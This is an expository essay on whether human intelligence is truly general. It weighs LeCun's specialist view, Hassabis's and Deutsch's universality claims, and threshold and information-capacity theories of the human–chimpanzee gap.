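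Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and Meta's former chief AI scientist, also thinks humans are specialists, but for a different reason. In February 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Human race years away from artificial general intelligence*, he said people think their intelligence is general because they can only imagine problems they can understand. He gave route planning, chess and equation solving as examples of tasks where humans are terrible and computers excel.

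*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), which LeCun also co-authored, argues that Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player of all time, is good at chess only by comparison with other humans, who are bad at it. Programs play far better than he does, and such programs aren't particularly hard to write. LeCun argues that humans play badly because they lack the memory to explore many lines of play. If each position allows about 30 moves, there are about 810,000 possible sequences for the next four moves.

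Other examples don't depend on speed or memory so obviously. Yampolskiy (2020), in *Human ≠ AGI*, quotes Chollet's example that people are much worse at finding the longest route through a set of points than the shortest. On the longest-route task, they do worse than even a crude rule that always goes next to the farthest point. Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, adds tasks that programs have managed but that he thinks no unaided human could learn, such as telling a person's sex, age and smoking habits from a picture of the back of the eye, or recovering a password from the sound of typing.

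LeCun's best example is a thought experiment. A surgeon cuts an infant's optic nerve, which has about a million fibres, and rejoins it through a device that shuffles the fibres, always in the same way. The device destroys no information, but neighbouring points in the scene no longer arrive next to each other in the brain. LeCun is sure that the child would never see as well as other people, because connections in the visual cortex are mostly local. A learner that assumed nothing about neighbours would do equally well with or without the device, though it would probably learn to see more slowly than an ordinary child. Nobody has done the experiment, but his prediction seems reasonable.

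LeCun also uses arithmetic to argue that the visual cortex can learn only a minute fraction of the possible ways of sorting what it receives into "yes" and "no". Suppose each fibre from the eye is either on or off. Two fibres can send four patterns, which can be sorted in 16 ways. Three fibres can send 8 patterns, which can be sorted in 256 ways. In general, n fibres give 2ⁿ patterns and 2 to the power 2ⁿ ways of sorting them, any of which a visual system might have to recognise. Specifying one way of sorting takes 2ⁿ bits, one for each pattern. A brain that could store a quadrillion bits would have too few for 50 fibres, and the eye has a million.

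The arithmetic is correct, but it applies to every brain and computer that could fit in the universe, so it is no help in distinguishing a human from an earthworm, let alone from a chimpanzee. Besides, nearly all these ways of sorting lack any pattern that anybody could use.

The Carlsen example is weak for a different reason. It concerns skill rather than generality. Goldfeder and colleagues say that humans adapt superbly within the range of tasks they evolved to address. But chess was not one of those tasks, and millions of people have learned to play it.

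### Hassabis's reply and the argument from limited resources

The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* covers the case LeCun made on a podcast and the reply from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. Hassabis wrote on the social network X in December 2025 that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He conceded that any finite system has to specialise to some extent in the problems it learns, but argued that the architecture of a general system can in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He called human brains and large AI models approximate Turing machines. A Turing machine is an idealised computer with a finite table of rules and an unlimited tape to write on, and the most capable ones can run any program.

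Hassabis thought it amazing that humans had invented chess at all, along with science and the 747, using brains that evolved for hunting and gathering. This is a good argument against the view that people can only learn what selection prepared them for. It is weaker evidence about a single brain, since nobody invented the 747 alone.

Hassabis's terms are also confusing, because he defends the claim that humans have general intelligence by arguing that they can learn anything computable, which is usually called universal intelligence. Goldfeder and colleagues use "universal" for acting intelligently in every computable environment. They take Hassabis's "general" to mean being able to adapt to any computable task given the time and resources. They deny that humans can do either. They consider it irrelevant whether brains approximate Turing machines, because people have finite memory, time and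 attention and so can handle only a tiny fraction of the possible problems. In their view, people feel general because they can't perceive their blind spots.

Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that limited resources favour specialists. If an agent spreads a fixed amount of energy over infinitely many tasks, each task gets nothing. They think it highly unlikely that an AI that had to fold both proteins and laundry would fold proteins as well as one that only folded proteins. When one neural network learns several tasks, the tasks can compete for its capacity and reduce its performance on each other, an effect known as negative transfer. They acknowledge that learning tasks with a common structure can improve performance instead.

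Limited resources favour a generalist over a specialist when tasks have a lot in common, and the reverse when they have little in common. Suppose an animal has 40 units of brain available for learning crafts, and each of ten crafts takes 10 units. If it learns each one separately, it can master four. But suppose 7 of those 10 units go on abilities that all ten crafts need, such as remembering a sequence of steps and planning ahead. An animal that can use the same 7 units for every craft needs only 7 + 10 × 3 = 37 units to master all ten.

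Goldfeder and colleagues want researchers to aim for what they call *superhuman adaptable intelligence* instead of artificial general intelligence. An AI would have this if it could learn to outdo humans at any task they can do, and to do useful tasks they can't. Its makers would measure progress by how fast it acquired new skills. Goldfeder and colleagues acknowledge that their proposal leaves open which tasks count as useful. They consider their definition closest to Chollet's, but they object to calling such an intelligence general and to using humans as the benchmark. An AI that met their definition would still have the enormous breadth of learning that most people want from a general intelligence, so their objection to the word "general" is mainly about the name.

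### No mind solves everything

Even if no mind can solve every problem, it doesn't follow from LeCun's premises that there is nothing special about humans. One argument for that conclusion uses cryptographic hash functions, which turn a text of any length into a string of fixed length. A computer can compute the hash of a text instantly, but nobody knows a practical way to recover the text from a good hash except by guessing.

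Suppose Erin picks 256 random bits and publishes their hash. A computer making a billion billion guesses a second would take, on average, more than 10⁵¹ years to find the bits. But a one-line program that happens to contain them, and only prints them, gives the right answer at once. No genius can match it without reading the program or getting the bits from Erin.

The argument then runs as follows:

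1. Some tiny programs solve problems that far more capable minds can't.
2. So no mind is perfectly general, and minds differ only in solving more problems or fewer.
3. So it isn't remarkable that humans can learn so much more than chimpanzees.

The first two steps are fine, but the third commits the continuum fallacy, which treats the lack of a sharp line between two things as proof that they don't differ. Nobody can say exactly how many hairs a man must lose to be bald, but some men are bald and others aren't. Neither humans nor chimpanzees can recover Erin's bits, but humans have sent probes to other planets. If the argument worked, it would also show that humans are no more general than bees.

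LeCun doesn't go this far. He and his co-authors say that humans can do, or quickly learn, a wide range of incredible things. Much of his case holds despite the fallacy. Humans aren't universal, their abilities don't set an upper limit for other minds, and a specialist may well beat them at any one task. He is also right that people are poor judges of their own breadth. If humans list domains to test themselves on, they will leave out the ones they can't imagine, so their results will overstate how broad their abilities are.

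However, chimpanzees also can't learn most of the things that humans can't. Suppose that, on a list of 2,000 tasks, humans can learn 1,000 and chimpanzees 20. Adding a million tasks that neither can learn reduces the human share from 50% to about 0.1% and the chimpanzee share from 1% to about 0.002%, but humans can still learn fifty times as many tasks as chimpanzees. Closing the gap would require many domains that chimpanzees can learn and humans can't.

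### Universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch holds almost the opposite view from LeCun. He calls people "universal explainers", meaning that they can in principle understand anything that any being could understand. Other minds might think faster or remember more, but humans could eventually follow any idea they had. If he is right, our ancestors became universal explainers at some point, and there is no higher level of generality to reach.

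One argument that human intelligence is universal comes from Turing machines. A person with a pencil and enough paper can carry out any program by hand, one step at a time. If a computer could simulate everything in nature, as many physicists believe, then a person could work through any of those simulations by hand. Similarly, an old computer and a new one can run the same programs if both have enough memory, differing only in how long they take.

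The gap below humans also seems different from the gap above them. Chimpanzees would never build a rocket, however long they had, unless they first evolved into something cleverer. It is much harder to name a useful thing that a superhuman mind could do and humanity never could. But LeCun would expect this difficulty even if such things exist, because humans would have trouble thinking of them.

The argument from Turing machines concerns what a person could compute in principle, however long it takes and whether or not they understand the computation. Suppose a neural network needs a billion multiplications to recognise what is in a picture. A clerk who did one every ten seconds would need more than 300 years to process that picture. She would get the right answer but might still have no idea how the network recognises anything.

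Finding a program is usually harder than running it. Suppose the shortest program for some skill is 100 bits long, and the learner can only try every program of that length. Testing all 10³⁰ or so at a billion a second would take about 40 trillion years. A machine that could compute anything computable, given unlimited memory and time, might therefore learn almost nothing in a lifetime. How much it learns depends on what it assumes about the world and how well it uses its experience, and both can vary by degree.

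Yampolskiy suggests testing whether humans can learn a task by estimating how long an average person would take to learn it and comparing this with 120 years, a generous human lifespan. If it would take longer, no human can learn the task in practice. A believer in universality can reply that humanity has many lifetimes, as well as writing and computers. That is true, but it concerns what a civilisation can learn rather than what a human brain can. Part of what needs explaining is why humans have a civilisation and chimpanzees don't.

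Turing-completeness is also much too common to separate humans from other animals. A system is Turing-complete if it could run any program given unlimited memory, and some very simple systems meet this standard. An example is Rule 110, a row of cells that are each black or white. At each step, a cell's new colour depends only on its current colour and those of its two neighbours, so the complete rules fit in a table with eight entries. With the right starting pattern, a long enough row can carry out any computation. A definition of universal intelligence that required only Turing-completeness would therefore include Rule 110.

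### A sharp boundary, and where it would lie

Thane Ruthenis, a writer on AI, thinks general intelligence is all or nothing because it depends on a method of planning that a mind either has or lacks. In his view, Turing-completeness lets a mind construct a mental description of any new environment, however abstract. A universally capable mind also needs the planning method, which must be able to use every such description as soon as the mind has constructed it.

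Ruthenis gives the example of a person who has lost all memory of noughts and crosses. She hears the rules and has an hour to think before she plays against a machine that moves at random. She will win easily. Ruthenis doubts that she prepares mainly by playing practice games in her head. She sees at once from the rules that the centre is a good square to take, since it lies on four of the eight winning lines. He thinks animals can't do this. An animal that finds an unfamiliar fruit has to taste it, and learns from that one experience both what the fruit is and whether to eat it.

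But the comparison is unfair to animals, because nobody can explain the rules of a game to a chimpanzee, so it never gets the chance to think about them for an hour. The woman has language, and although she has forgotten this game, she knows many ideas about games that other people taught her. She and the chimpanzee may plan in the same way, but she has far more concepts to plan with.

Critics of a sharp human boundary add that computers have long been Turing-complete and that programmers have long given them methods of planning. Even attempts to approximate AIXI, whose planning is fully general, have not produced anything like a human mind. MuZero also plans, yet each trained copy plays only one game. Ruthenis could fairly answer that MuZero needs a huge amount of practice before it can plan in a new game, while the woman needs none. But many amounts of practice lie between none and a huge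 amount, so the difference looks like one of degree.

Ruthenis grants that other animals may have the same algorithm and use it on poorer material. He says that a weak general intelligence is very hard to tell apart from a large stock of learned responses. This concession seriously weakens his argument, because if the algorithm marks the boundary and chimpanzees already have it, the boundary lies far below humans. Crossing it then can't be what separated humans from chimpanzees, and something else has to explain human achievements such as rockets.

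### No single scale

The philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel reject the idea that minds can be ranked on a single line from less to more intelligent. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026), they define intelligence much as Legg and Hutter do, by how well a mind achieves goals in environments, but they see no non-arbitrary way to weight all the possible goals and environments. On their view, general intelligence is therefore a matter of degree along many dimensions, with no sharp break between narrow and general. They presume that apes also have general intelligence.

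Chilson and Schwitzgebel use the term *strange intelligence* for minds whose pattern of strengths and weaknesses differs from the human one. AI is their main example. An image classifier may be right about a huge range of pictures and then mistake a strawberry for a toy poodle, which no human would do. They argue that a mistake like this doesn't show that the classifier lacks intelligence. Humans fall for optical illusions, and those errors might look just as ridiculous to a mind that didn't make them, but nobody thinks they show that humans lack general intelligence.

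To show that humans are narrow as well, they list places where almost any human plan would quickly fail, including the deep sea and interstellar space. This argument is less convincing, because people have reached both in machines they designed, which is evidence of generality.

People can still compare minds without a single scale. In an invented example, a human scores 9, 9 and 2 on three abilities, and a chimpanzee scores 2, 3 and 3. The chimpanzee is better at the third ability, so the overall result depends on how much weight each ability gets. But if the first two count equally, the chimpanzee comes out ahead only when the third has more than about 87% of the total weight. Nearly all reasonable weightings can therefore give the same answer about which of two minds is broader, even if they give different answers about how much broader. Chilson and Schwitzgebel make this kind of judgement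 when they say that chess machines are narrower than humans "by almost any plausible metric of narrowness."

### Disputes about words and disputes about the world

Some of these disagreements would disappear if everyone used the same definitions. Yampolskiy calls an agent general only if it can learn anything that another agent can learn. Hassabis calls a system general if it could learn anything computable with enough time and memory. LeCun takes "general intelligence" to mean human-level intelligence, and thinks it is a bad name for it. The choice of definition doesn't change what anyone should expect Carlsen, a chimpanzee or a chess program to do. Similarly, people who argue about whether the mind consists of modules may agree about how the mind works and disagree only about how strictly to define a module.

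The argument about limited resources is empirical, because it depends on how much of the mental work in one domain also serves others. If the overlap is small, evolution should produce collections of specialists, and human breadth is very puzzling. If the overlap is large, a modest improvement in something every domain uses could make an animal better at all of them.

LeCun's thought experiment also raises the factual question of whether the child with the shuffled optic nerve would eventually see normally. LeCun expects human learning to suffer badly when a task breaks the assumptions evolution built into the brain. Someone who thinks the cortex can learn from almost any input should expect the child to see normally in the end.

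Deutsch and Ruthenis disagree with their critics about whether humans have an ability that chimpanzees lack altogether. Ruthenis's example can't settle this, because the woman in it starts with language and a lifetime of teaching. A better comparison would be to give humans and chimpanzees the same unfamiliar problem and the same information about it, without using words, and record how much experience each needs to solve it.

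## The view that more of the same produced the human step

Humans may think in much the same way as chimpanzees but have more of whatever does the thinking. Proponents of this view have to explain how a modest increase in something all apes have could lead to moon rockets, and they usually appeal to a threshold effect. Yudkowsky and Soares defend a loose version, which leaves open what increased. Cantlon and Piantadosi defend a stricter one, in which the brain gained information capacity but no new faculty.

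### One cause behind many skills

The looser version starts from the sheer number of crafts that humans learn better than chimpanzees do:

1. Humans far outdo chimpanzees at metalworking, navigation, surgery and thousands of other crafts, although selection never favoured our ancestors for being good at most of them.
2. If these crafts made unrelated demands on the mind, humans would need a separate lucky advantage in each.
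3. That is hardly credible, so the crafts must share underlying subproblems, such as keeping a long plan in mind or correcting a movement while making it.
4. Some set of improvements to an ordinary ape brain therefore let humans solve those subproblems better.
5. The improvements were small and gradual but the results were not, so at some point the improvements passed a threshold.

The coincidence would be enormous. If humans had an even chance of beating chimpanzees at each of 20 unrelated crafts, their chance of winning at all 20 would be about one in a million.

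People easily overlook what crafts have in common. A ship's captain and a smith both adjust their movements as they go, with the help of a part of the brain called the cerebellum, and both carry out large plans made up of smaller ones. An ancient Greek, who had never heard of the cerebellum, might well have thought their skills were quite different because ships and anvils look nothing alike. Much of the brain's work is still a mystery, so the crafts probably have more in common than anyone can see today. But not every task draws on the same abilities; Deep Blue, for example, played superb chess with machinery that was no use for anything else.

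The shared subproblems could also be quite different from planning or control of movement. If humans were just better pupils, they would be better at every craft that anyone could teach them, even if the crafts had nothing else in common. A new faculty, such as language, could also help with thousands of crafts at once. So the argument for a common cause is sound, but it fits all the main views of the human step. Only the claim about small improvements and a threshold favours "more of the same".

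*Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, from If Anyone Builds It, supports that claim with anatomy. Humans and chimpanzees both have a visual cortex, an amygdala and a hippocampus, and humans have no extra part for engineering. The main visible difference is size, and our ancestors' brains grew bit by bit. *Unraveling mechanisms of human brain evolution* also finds few qualitative differences between human brains and those of other primates. Even Broca's and Wernicke's areas, which humans use for language, have counterparts in other primates.

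The human brain differs from other primate brains in wiring as well as size. *Brain areas for reversible symbolic reference* describes the arcuate fasciculus, a bundle of fibres that strongly connects the language areas of the human brain. In other primates, including chimpanzees, the bundle is smaller and doesn't reach as far. *If Anyone Builds It* allows for "some wiring differences" of this kind. A thicker, longer bundle is still a difference of degree, but it is distinct from having more brain overall and could have had its own effects.

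### The chain reaction

If Anyone Builds It compares the human step with nuclear fission. When a neutron splits a uranium atom, the atom releases more neutrons, which may split other atoms. Let *k* be the average number of further splits that each split causes. One split then leads to a total of

1 + k + k² + k³ + … = 1/(1 − k)

splits, counting the first, as long as k is below 1. If k is 1 or more, the sum has no limit and the reaction continues until something stops it, such as a shortage of uranium.

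| k | Total after 100 rounds | Total after 1,000 rounds | Total in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 63 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 100 | 1,000 | no limit |
| 1.01 | 170 | about 2.1 million | no limit |

Raising k from 0.5 to 0.9 adds eight splits to the total, while raising it from 0.9 to 0.99 adds 90. Just above 1, the total becomes unlimited, although each neutron behaves as before. An engineer who adds uranium gradually raises k smoothly and at some point gets an explosion.

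The table also shows that a reaction may pass the threshold without much happening at first. After 100 rounds, the total for k = 1.01 is less than three times the total for k = 0.99, but after 1,000 rounds it is about 20,000 times as large. If our ancestors passed a similar threshold, those who lived just afterward may have seemed unremarkable.

The comparison between minds and chain reactions is much older than Yudkowsky and Soares's book. Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, likened an idea entering a mind to a neutron entering an atomic pile. He thought most human minds were "subcritical", meaning that an idea presented to one would on average lead to less than one idea in reply. Only a fairly small proportion would turn an idea into a whole theory.

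If Turing was right, k is below 1 inside most human heads, so a chain reaction of ideas would usually have to run between people. Suppose each new toolmaking technique reaches three other people, and each of them has a 30% chance of adding an improvement that spreads in the same way. Then k is 3 × 0.3 = 0.9, and a new technique leads on average to ten techniques, including itself. If slightly better brains raise the chance to 35%, k is 1.05 and the improvements could continue indefinitely. But k would also pass 1 if brains stayed the same and each technique reached four people, since 4 × 0.3 = 1.2. A threshold of this kind could therefore have depended on brains, social life or both.

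Yudkowsky and Soares don't offer a candidate for k, and say they don't know what carried humans over the threshold. *If Anyone Builds It* suggests that it could have been communication, or a grasp of abstract concepts that made communication worth having. It could also have been something nobody has thought of, or a mixture of abilities that all had to be good enough before they were much use together.

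Such a mixture can produce a threshold effect without any chain reaction. If making a tool requires ten steps and each has to go right, a toolmaker who gets each step right half the time succeeds about once in a thousand attempts. At 80% per step the success rate is 11%, and at 90% it is 35%. The success rate can't exceed 100%, but a moderate improvement per step still makes an impractical tool practical.

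This view doesn't require intelligence to be a single quantity. *Is "intelligence" a simple scalar quantity?*, from If Anyone Builds It, says that it isn't one, but that there is still a clear, qualitative gap between humans and chimpanzees. In the toolmaking example, k depends on how inventive people are and on how many others they teach, and either could rise without the other.

The nuclear comparison is good evidence that small changes can have huge effects, but not that they did in humans. A new faculty could have started a chain reaction just as well as a bigger brain could. Yudkowsky and Soares's list of candidates includes communication, which many believers in a new faculty would cite in support of their own view.

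### More capacity and no new faculty

Cantlon and Piantadosi argue that everything distinctive about human thought comes from a genetic change that increased how much information the human brain can store and pass between systems such as memory, attention and learning. They think the increase had to be global because better social reasoning would be little use to an animal that couldn't pass its conclusions on to memory and inference.

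One argument for this view is that theories of a single new faculty explain too little. Language, mathematics and logic require such different things that a special adaptation for one is unlikely to account for the others. Researchers have tended to pick their own subject as the crucial one, and they can't all be right. A theory could instead posit a separate adaptation for each ability, but then it could explain any ability by adding another adaptation.

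Cantlon and Piantadosi predict that other species will have some success at every task that supposedly only humans can do. They also predict that humans will do better than other species on basic tests of learning and memory, even those with only a few items, and that small increases in capacity will make new kinds of thinking possible.

The evidence fits the first two predictions fairly well. For example, some chimpanzees can match pairs of objects by whether the two members are the same or different, and humans learn arbitrary sequences much faster than other animals. But many rival theories make the same predictions. Natural selection usually builds on what is already there, so a new faculty would probably have partial forms in other apes too. The theory depends mainly on the third prediction, and most of the support for that prediction comes from computation.

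### Why three items are not enough

To notice that ABAB repeats, a learner has to compare the second AB with the first. A learner who can hold only three items in mind has ABA, which might continue as ABAC or ABAA, or might be complete. When the next B arrives, the first A drops out and leaves BAB, so she never has two whole pairs in mind at once, however long she watches the series.

She could still continue the series by learning that B follows A and A follows B, which requires remembering only the latest item. But these links are useless for CDCD, whereas someone who has noticed the repetition can recognise it in any letters. So extra memory matters most for learning rules that carry over to new material, which are what make a learner general.

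Cantlon and Piantadosi give other examples that involve four items. An analogy such as "dog is to wolf as cat is to cougar" has four terms, and a phrase nested inside another looks different from a plain list only with at least four elements. They suggest that children make major advances when they can first combine four items in one relation. In support, they cite a finding about false-belief tests, which check whether a child understands that someone else can be mistaken. Among children aged three to five, the ability to relate several items to one another explained 80% of the age-related variation in scores.

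The ages are uncertain, though. Cantlon and Piantadosi say in one place that children between three and five can represent relations across four items, and in another that children represent relations of this kind at eleven. Such a wide range makes it easy to match an increase in capacity with almost any advance in childhood.

To make the argument more general, Cantlon and Piantadosi used a computer model that describes a sequence by writing a short program that produces it. The model has a small set of operations, such as pairing, repeating and reversing. For the sequence *abbabbabb*, it might pair *b* with *b*, pair *a* with the result, and repeat that three times. It can then extend the sequence to any length by changing the number of repetitions.

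One analysis compared the length of every possible sequence with that of the shortest program that would produce it. If the program is shorter, the sequence has a pattern that a learner could find. If not, even an ideal learner can do no better than memorise the sequence. Very short sequences generally had no shorter program. Patterns began to appear once the learner could use more than four or five items.

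The exact number depends on which operations the model has and how one counts the length of a program. Suppose every operation, letter and number counts as one symbol. "Repeat, pair, *a*, *b*, 2" is then five symbols long and produces the four letters of *abab*, so the program saves nothing. Changing the 2 to a 3 keeps the program at five symbols but produces the six letters of *ababab*. By this crude count a learner would need six items, not four. Legg and Hutter's measure had a similar problem because it depended on the choice of programming language. Some minimum must exist in any reasonable language, but the model doesn't show that this minimum falls between chimpanzees and humans.

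### A theorem about memory

Cantlon and Piantadosi also appeal to a theorem about which sets of strings a machine can recognise. A set of strings is a *regular language* if a machine with a fixed amount of memory can recognise its members, however long they are. Strings that alternate A and B form a regular language, since the machine has to store only the last letter. Strings with some number of As followed by the same number of Bs don't form one, because the machine has to store the number of As, and for a long enough string that number won't fit in a fixed amount of memory.

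According to the theorem, a machine whose memory grows with the length of the string, n, but more slowly than log log n, can recognise only regular languages, just like a machine with fixed memory. These languages are the simplest class of patterns. The threshold is very low. With logarithms to base 2, log log n is 2 for a string of 16 letters, 4 for one of 65,536 letters and 6 for one of about 18 billion billion.

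Cantlon and Piantadosi describe this as a "quantum jump", and cite a related result, the space hierarchy theorem. A computer with substantially more memory for inputs of a given length can solve problems that one with less memory can't. By contrast, giving a Turing machine a second tape doesn't let it solve more problems. They take such results to show how much a system's abilities depend on the amount of memory it has.

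Both theorems concern inputs that grow without limit, so they are only analogies for brains. A brain doesn't get bigger when the sentence it hears gets longer. Without pencil and paper, humans can therefore recognise only regular languages, just like chimpanzees. Cantlon and Piantadosi themselves point out that people get lost in sentences such as "The senator the chef the mouse saw attacked laughed", which have only two levels of nesting. They also propose that evolution doubled human information capacity, but doubling a machine's memory doesn't change how fast that memory grows with n, so a machine that was below the threshold would stay below it.

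The ABAB example still holds despite this objection because its task and amount of memory are fixed. But the claim that one task has a threshold is much weaker than the theorem, and researchers would have to check each task separately for a threshold.

The comparison with a second tape also works only if we ignore time. He and Wu (2026), in *How Finite Brains Generalize Without Bound*, note that each added tape increases what a Turing machine can do when the machine must take one step per input symbol. Animals often have to keep up with their input too, so the design of a brain may matter as well as its size.

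He and Wu distinguish having a rule from being able to apply it to long inputs. Suppose two learners have to repeat strings of symbols backwards. One stores each symbol under its position in the string. If she has practised only on strings of up to 40 symbols, she does not know what to do at position 41. The other moves a counter up one step for each symbol she hears. To answer, she moves it back down, at each step giving the symbol she heard when the counter last showed that value. She doesn't need to know the value, so the same few rules work for strings of any length.

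He and Wu built a machine with a memory of the second kind and let it learn the rules for using that memory. They trained it on strings of no more than five symbols, then enlarged its memory, and it reversed a string of a million symbols without error. A standard neural network that had learned to reverse strings of 40 symbols perfectly did no better than chance by 50. The extra memory helped the machine because it had already learned a rule that could use it.

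This supports the capacity theory in one respect, since an animal could have the right rule and fail only because its memory is too small. But it also suggests that an animal could have plenty of memory and still generalise badly. He and Wu add that a learner with spare memory can store its examples instead of finding the rule behind them. Their work is a preprint about artificial machines, and its account of the brain is speculative, but it shows that more capacity doesn't necessarily make a learner more general.

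### Measuring capacity without going in a circle

It would be circular to say that chimpanzees learn sequences slowly because they have little information capacity, if the only evidence for their low capacity is their slow learning. Supporters of the theory need to measure capacity separately from the abilities it is meant to explain.

Cantlon and Piantadosi acknowledge that this is difficult and suggest several methods, one of which uses reaction times. An animal presses the button next to whichever light comes on. The light conveys 1 bit of information if it is one of two equally likely lights, and 3 bits if it is one of eight. An animal that takes 0.3 seconds longer with eight lights than with two needs about 0.15 seconds per extra bit. Researchers could measure this rate in several species and use it to predict how quickly each would learn to use tools or recognise analogies. Accurate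 predictions would be impressive, because pressing a button next to a light has little to do with either skill.

Counting the items an animal can remember is less reliable, because people compress what they remember. A person who recognises 1, 9, 6, 9 as the year of the first Moon landing has to remember one item, while a chimpanzee has to remember four. The difference reflects the person's knowledge as well as her capacity. Cantlon and Piantadosi also accept that capacity may vary with the material, so that two species might be equal in simple vision but not in recognising objects, or might handle social information and tools differently. If each kind of material has its own capacity, that would largely undermine the idea that one global capacity increased.

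An animal may also fail a test of sequence memory because it doesn't understand the task. Reindl, Seed and colleagues (2025), in *Humans may not have a uniquely enhanced sequence memory*, designed a test in which order had an obvious physical effect. An experimenter put two things into an opaque tube, one after the other. If a ball of paper went in before the reward, it blocked the tube and the reward stayed there. If the reward went in first, it fell through and was lost. The participant then chose between the tube and a smaller but certain reward. In a second version, the order predicted the reward's location just as well, but the reward came from a separate box, so there was no visible reason for the order to matter.

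People did better when they could see why the order mattered. Without that help, children found the task difficult until they were 10 or 11. Seven-year-olds can follow a story, so their difficulty is unlikely to come from a memory too small to hold two items. One chimpanzee passed the version with a visible cause, but only after exceeding the preset limit of 300 trials, and too few chimpanzees completed the test to compare the two versions. The study is therefore weak evidence about chimpanzees, but better evidence that a low score need not mean a low capacity, especially since people in a literate culture have spent years practising with sequences.

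Even if the gap in sequence memory is real, it may not reflect a global capacity. *Memory for stimulus sequences* (Ghirlanda, Lind and Enquist, 2017) collected the 108 experiments on 14 species that Cantlon and Piantadosi use, and found that other animals have only a limited ability to tell ordered sequences apart. Lind and Anna Jon-And have since developed this idea into the "sequence hypothesis", which holds that only humans can recognise and remember the exact order of events (Stockholm University, *The difference between human and animal language*). That would be a specific advantage in memory for order, and the same experiments fit it at least as well as they fit a difference in global capacity.

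The sequence hypothesis has critics too. *Model-based animal cognition slips through the sequence bottleneck* (2025) argues that mammals and birds clearly simulate events in their minds, so any difficulty they have with sequences must be more limited than Lind and Jon-And think. But *Can monkeys and apes use sequence order to resolve perceptual ambiguity?* found no evidence that two macaques and a language-trained bonobo used order as humans do to interpret ambiguous material, though three animals are too few to settle the matter. It would be more useful to compare humans with other animals on tasks that depend on order and on equally demanding tasks that don't. If humans are ahead by a similar margin on both, that favours a global capacity.

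### Gradual change without more capacity

Selection could also have changed how brains learn without increasing how much they can hold. Lotem and Halpern (2025), in *Evolution of diverse (and advanced) cognitive abilities through adaptive fine-tuning of learning*, say that nobody has explained how extra neurons produce advanced thinking. They propose that selection mainly adjusts how fast memories strengthen and fade, and what animals pay attention to. These settings determine which experiences an animal combines into larger units, or chunks, as a child combines syllables into words.

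In their example, a memory gains 1 unit each time the animal meets something, loses 0.1 units a minute, and becomes permanent if it reaches 4 units. If the animal meets the thing every five minutes, the memory gains a net 0.5 units each time and becomes permanent in about half an hour. With a loss of 0.15 units a minute, this would take an hour. With a loss of 0.2 units a minute, the memory would fade completely before the next meeting, and the animal would never learn, even with unlimited room for memories. So a small change in a single setting can also produce a threshold effect.

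A slower rate of fading isn't always better, because the animal would then remember coincidences and store so many useless combinations that it would generalise poorly. Lotem and Halpern think the human advantage with sequences could come from different settings of a process that other animals share. Like Cantlon and Piantadosi, they see no need for a new faculty, but they think extra neurons help only where an animal already has a use for more storage or better connections.

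### Large brains, culture and a single case

Elephants and many whales have larger brains than humans, but they haven't developed advanced technology. The usual reply is that the number of neurons matters more than brain volume. *Scaling the human niche* (2025) finds that primates have more neurons in the cortex for their brain size than other mammals do, and that humans have the most of any species in its data. It attributes this largely to humans being large primates. Its claim that mental capacity follows from these numbers is speculative, as the paper notes.

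Cantlon and Piantadosi refer sometimes to the number of neurons and sometimes to how densely they are packed. The difference matters for crows, which perform much like monkeys and apes on many tasks. They attribute this to a similar density of neurons, but a crow's brain is so small that it has far fewer neurons than a chimpanzee's. Crows therefore do surprisingly well if the number of neurons is what matters, while a theory based on density alone implies that a large brain should have no advantage over a small one packed just as tightly. Cantlon and Piantadosi could combine number and density, but they would need to specify how before looking at which animals do well.

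Another objection is that culture may have come first. If our ancestors already had useful techniques to learn from one another, individuals who could remember more would have had more surviving children, and capacity would have risen as a result. Cantlon and Piantadosi are willing to accept this, since they present their theory as an account of how human minds changed and leave open why. But if they are right about how and their critics are right about why, capacity was only one part of a cycle, and calling it the cause of the human step would be misleading.

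Culture also increases capacity within a lifetime. Someone who knows the word "hundred" doesn't have to think of ten tens, and writing lets people store far more than they can remember. *Humans 40,000 y ago developed a system of conventional signs* applies the capacity theory to sequences of signs made by early hunter-gatherers in Europe. By its measure, producing these sequences took about as much information capacity as producing the earliest forerunner of Mesopotamian cuneiform, but less than later stages of that script. The script developed over a few centuries, far too short a time for brains to have changed much, so this measure of capacity must at least partly reflect culture.

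Cantlon and Piantadosi reply that culture can't be the whole explanation, because apes that receive intensive social teaching still don't reach the level of a human child. That is a good reason to think humans inherit some advantage in learning, but it doesn't show that the advantage is a global capacity.

Finally, humans differ from chimpanzees in brain size, wiring, language, length of childhood and much else, and one species is too few to show which difference mattered. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2024) raises the possibility that human intelligence evolved several times among the hominins, and that our own species drove the others to extinction. Even so, these species would all have been close relatives with similar bodies and ways of life, so comparing them would do little to separate the possible causes.

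Comparisons among other living species provide many more cases for testing whether learning improves steadily with capacity. But they can't show whether a further increase in capacity would let a species build rockets, because no other living species has had a large enough increase.

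## The view that humans gained a new kind of thinking

Some researchers think extra capacity would only have given our ancestors better versions of abilities they already had. They think humans at some point began to do something with information that no other living animal does. They disagree about what it was: comparing relations, joining words into nested units, remembering the order of events, or imagining situations and sharing them with other people. Supporters of each theory have to answer Cantlon and Piantadosi's objection that a single new ability could hardly have made people better at so many things.

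### Relations between relations

Preschool children can see that a bird is to its nest as a dog is to its doghouse, even though the bird looks nothing like the dog and the nest looks nothing like the doghouse. Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli (2008), in *Darwin's mistake*, argue that only humans can make such comparisons. They accept that animals notice relations they can perceive, such as two pictures looking the same. But comparing relations that look nothing alike requires keeping track of roles. In "John loves Mary", John and Mary have different roles, so swapping them changes the meaning. Someone who understands the role of the lover can assign it to anybody, regardless of that person's appearance.

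Psychologists have tried to test for this ability with relational matching. An animal sees a sample pair and then chooses between two other pairs. If the sample is AA, the right choice is BB, not CD, because BB is also a pair of identical items. If the sample is EF, the right choice is GH, not JJ. Nothing in the sample appears among the choices, so the animal can't succeed by picking an object it has just seen.

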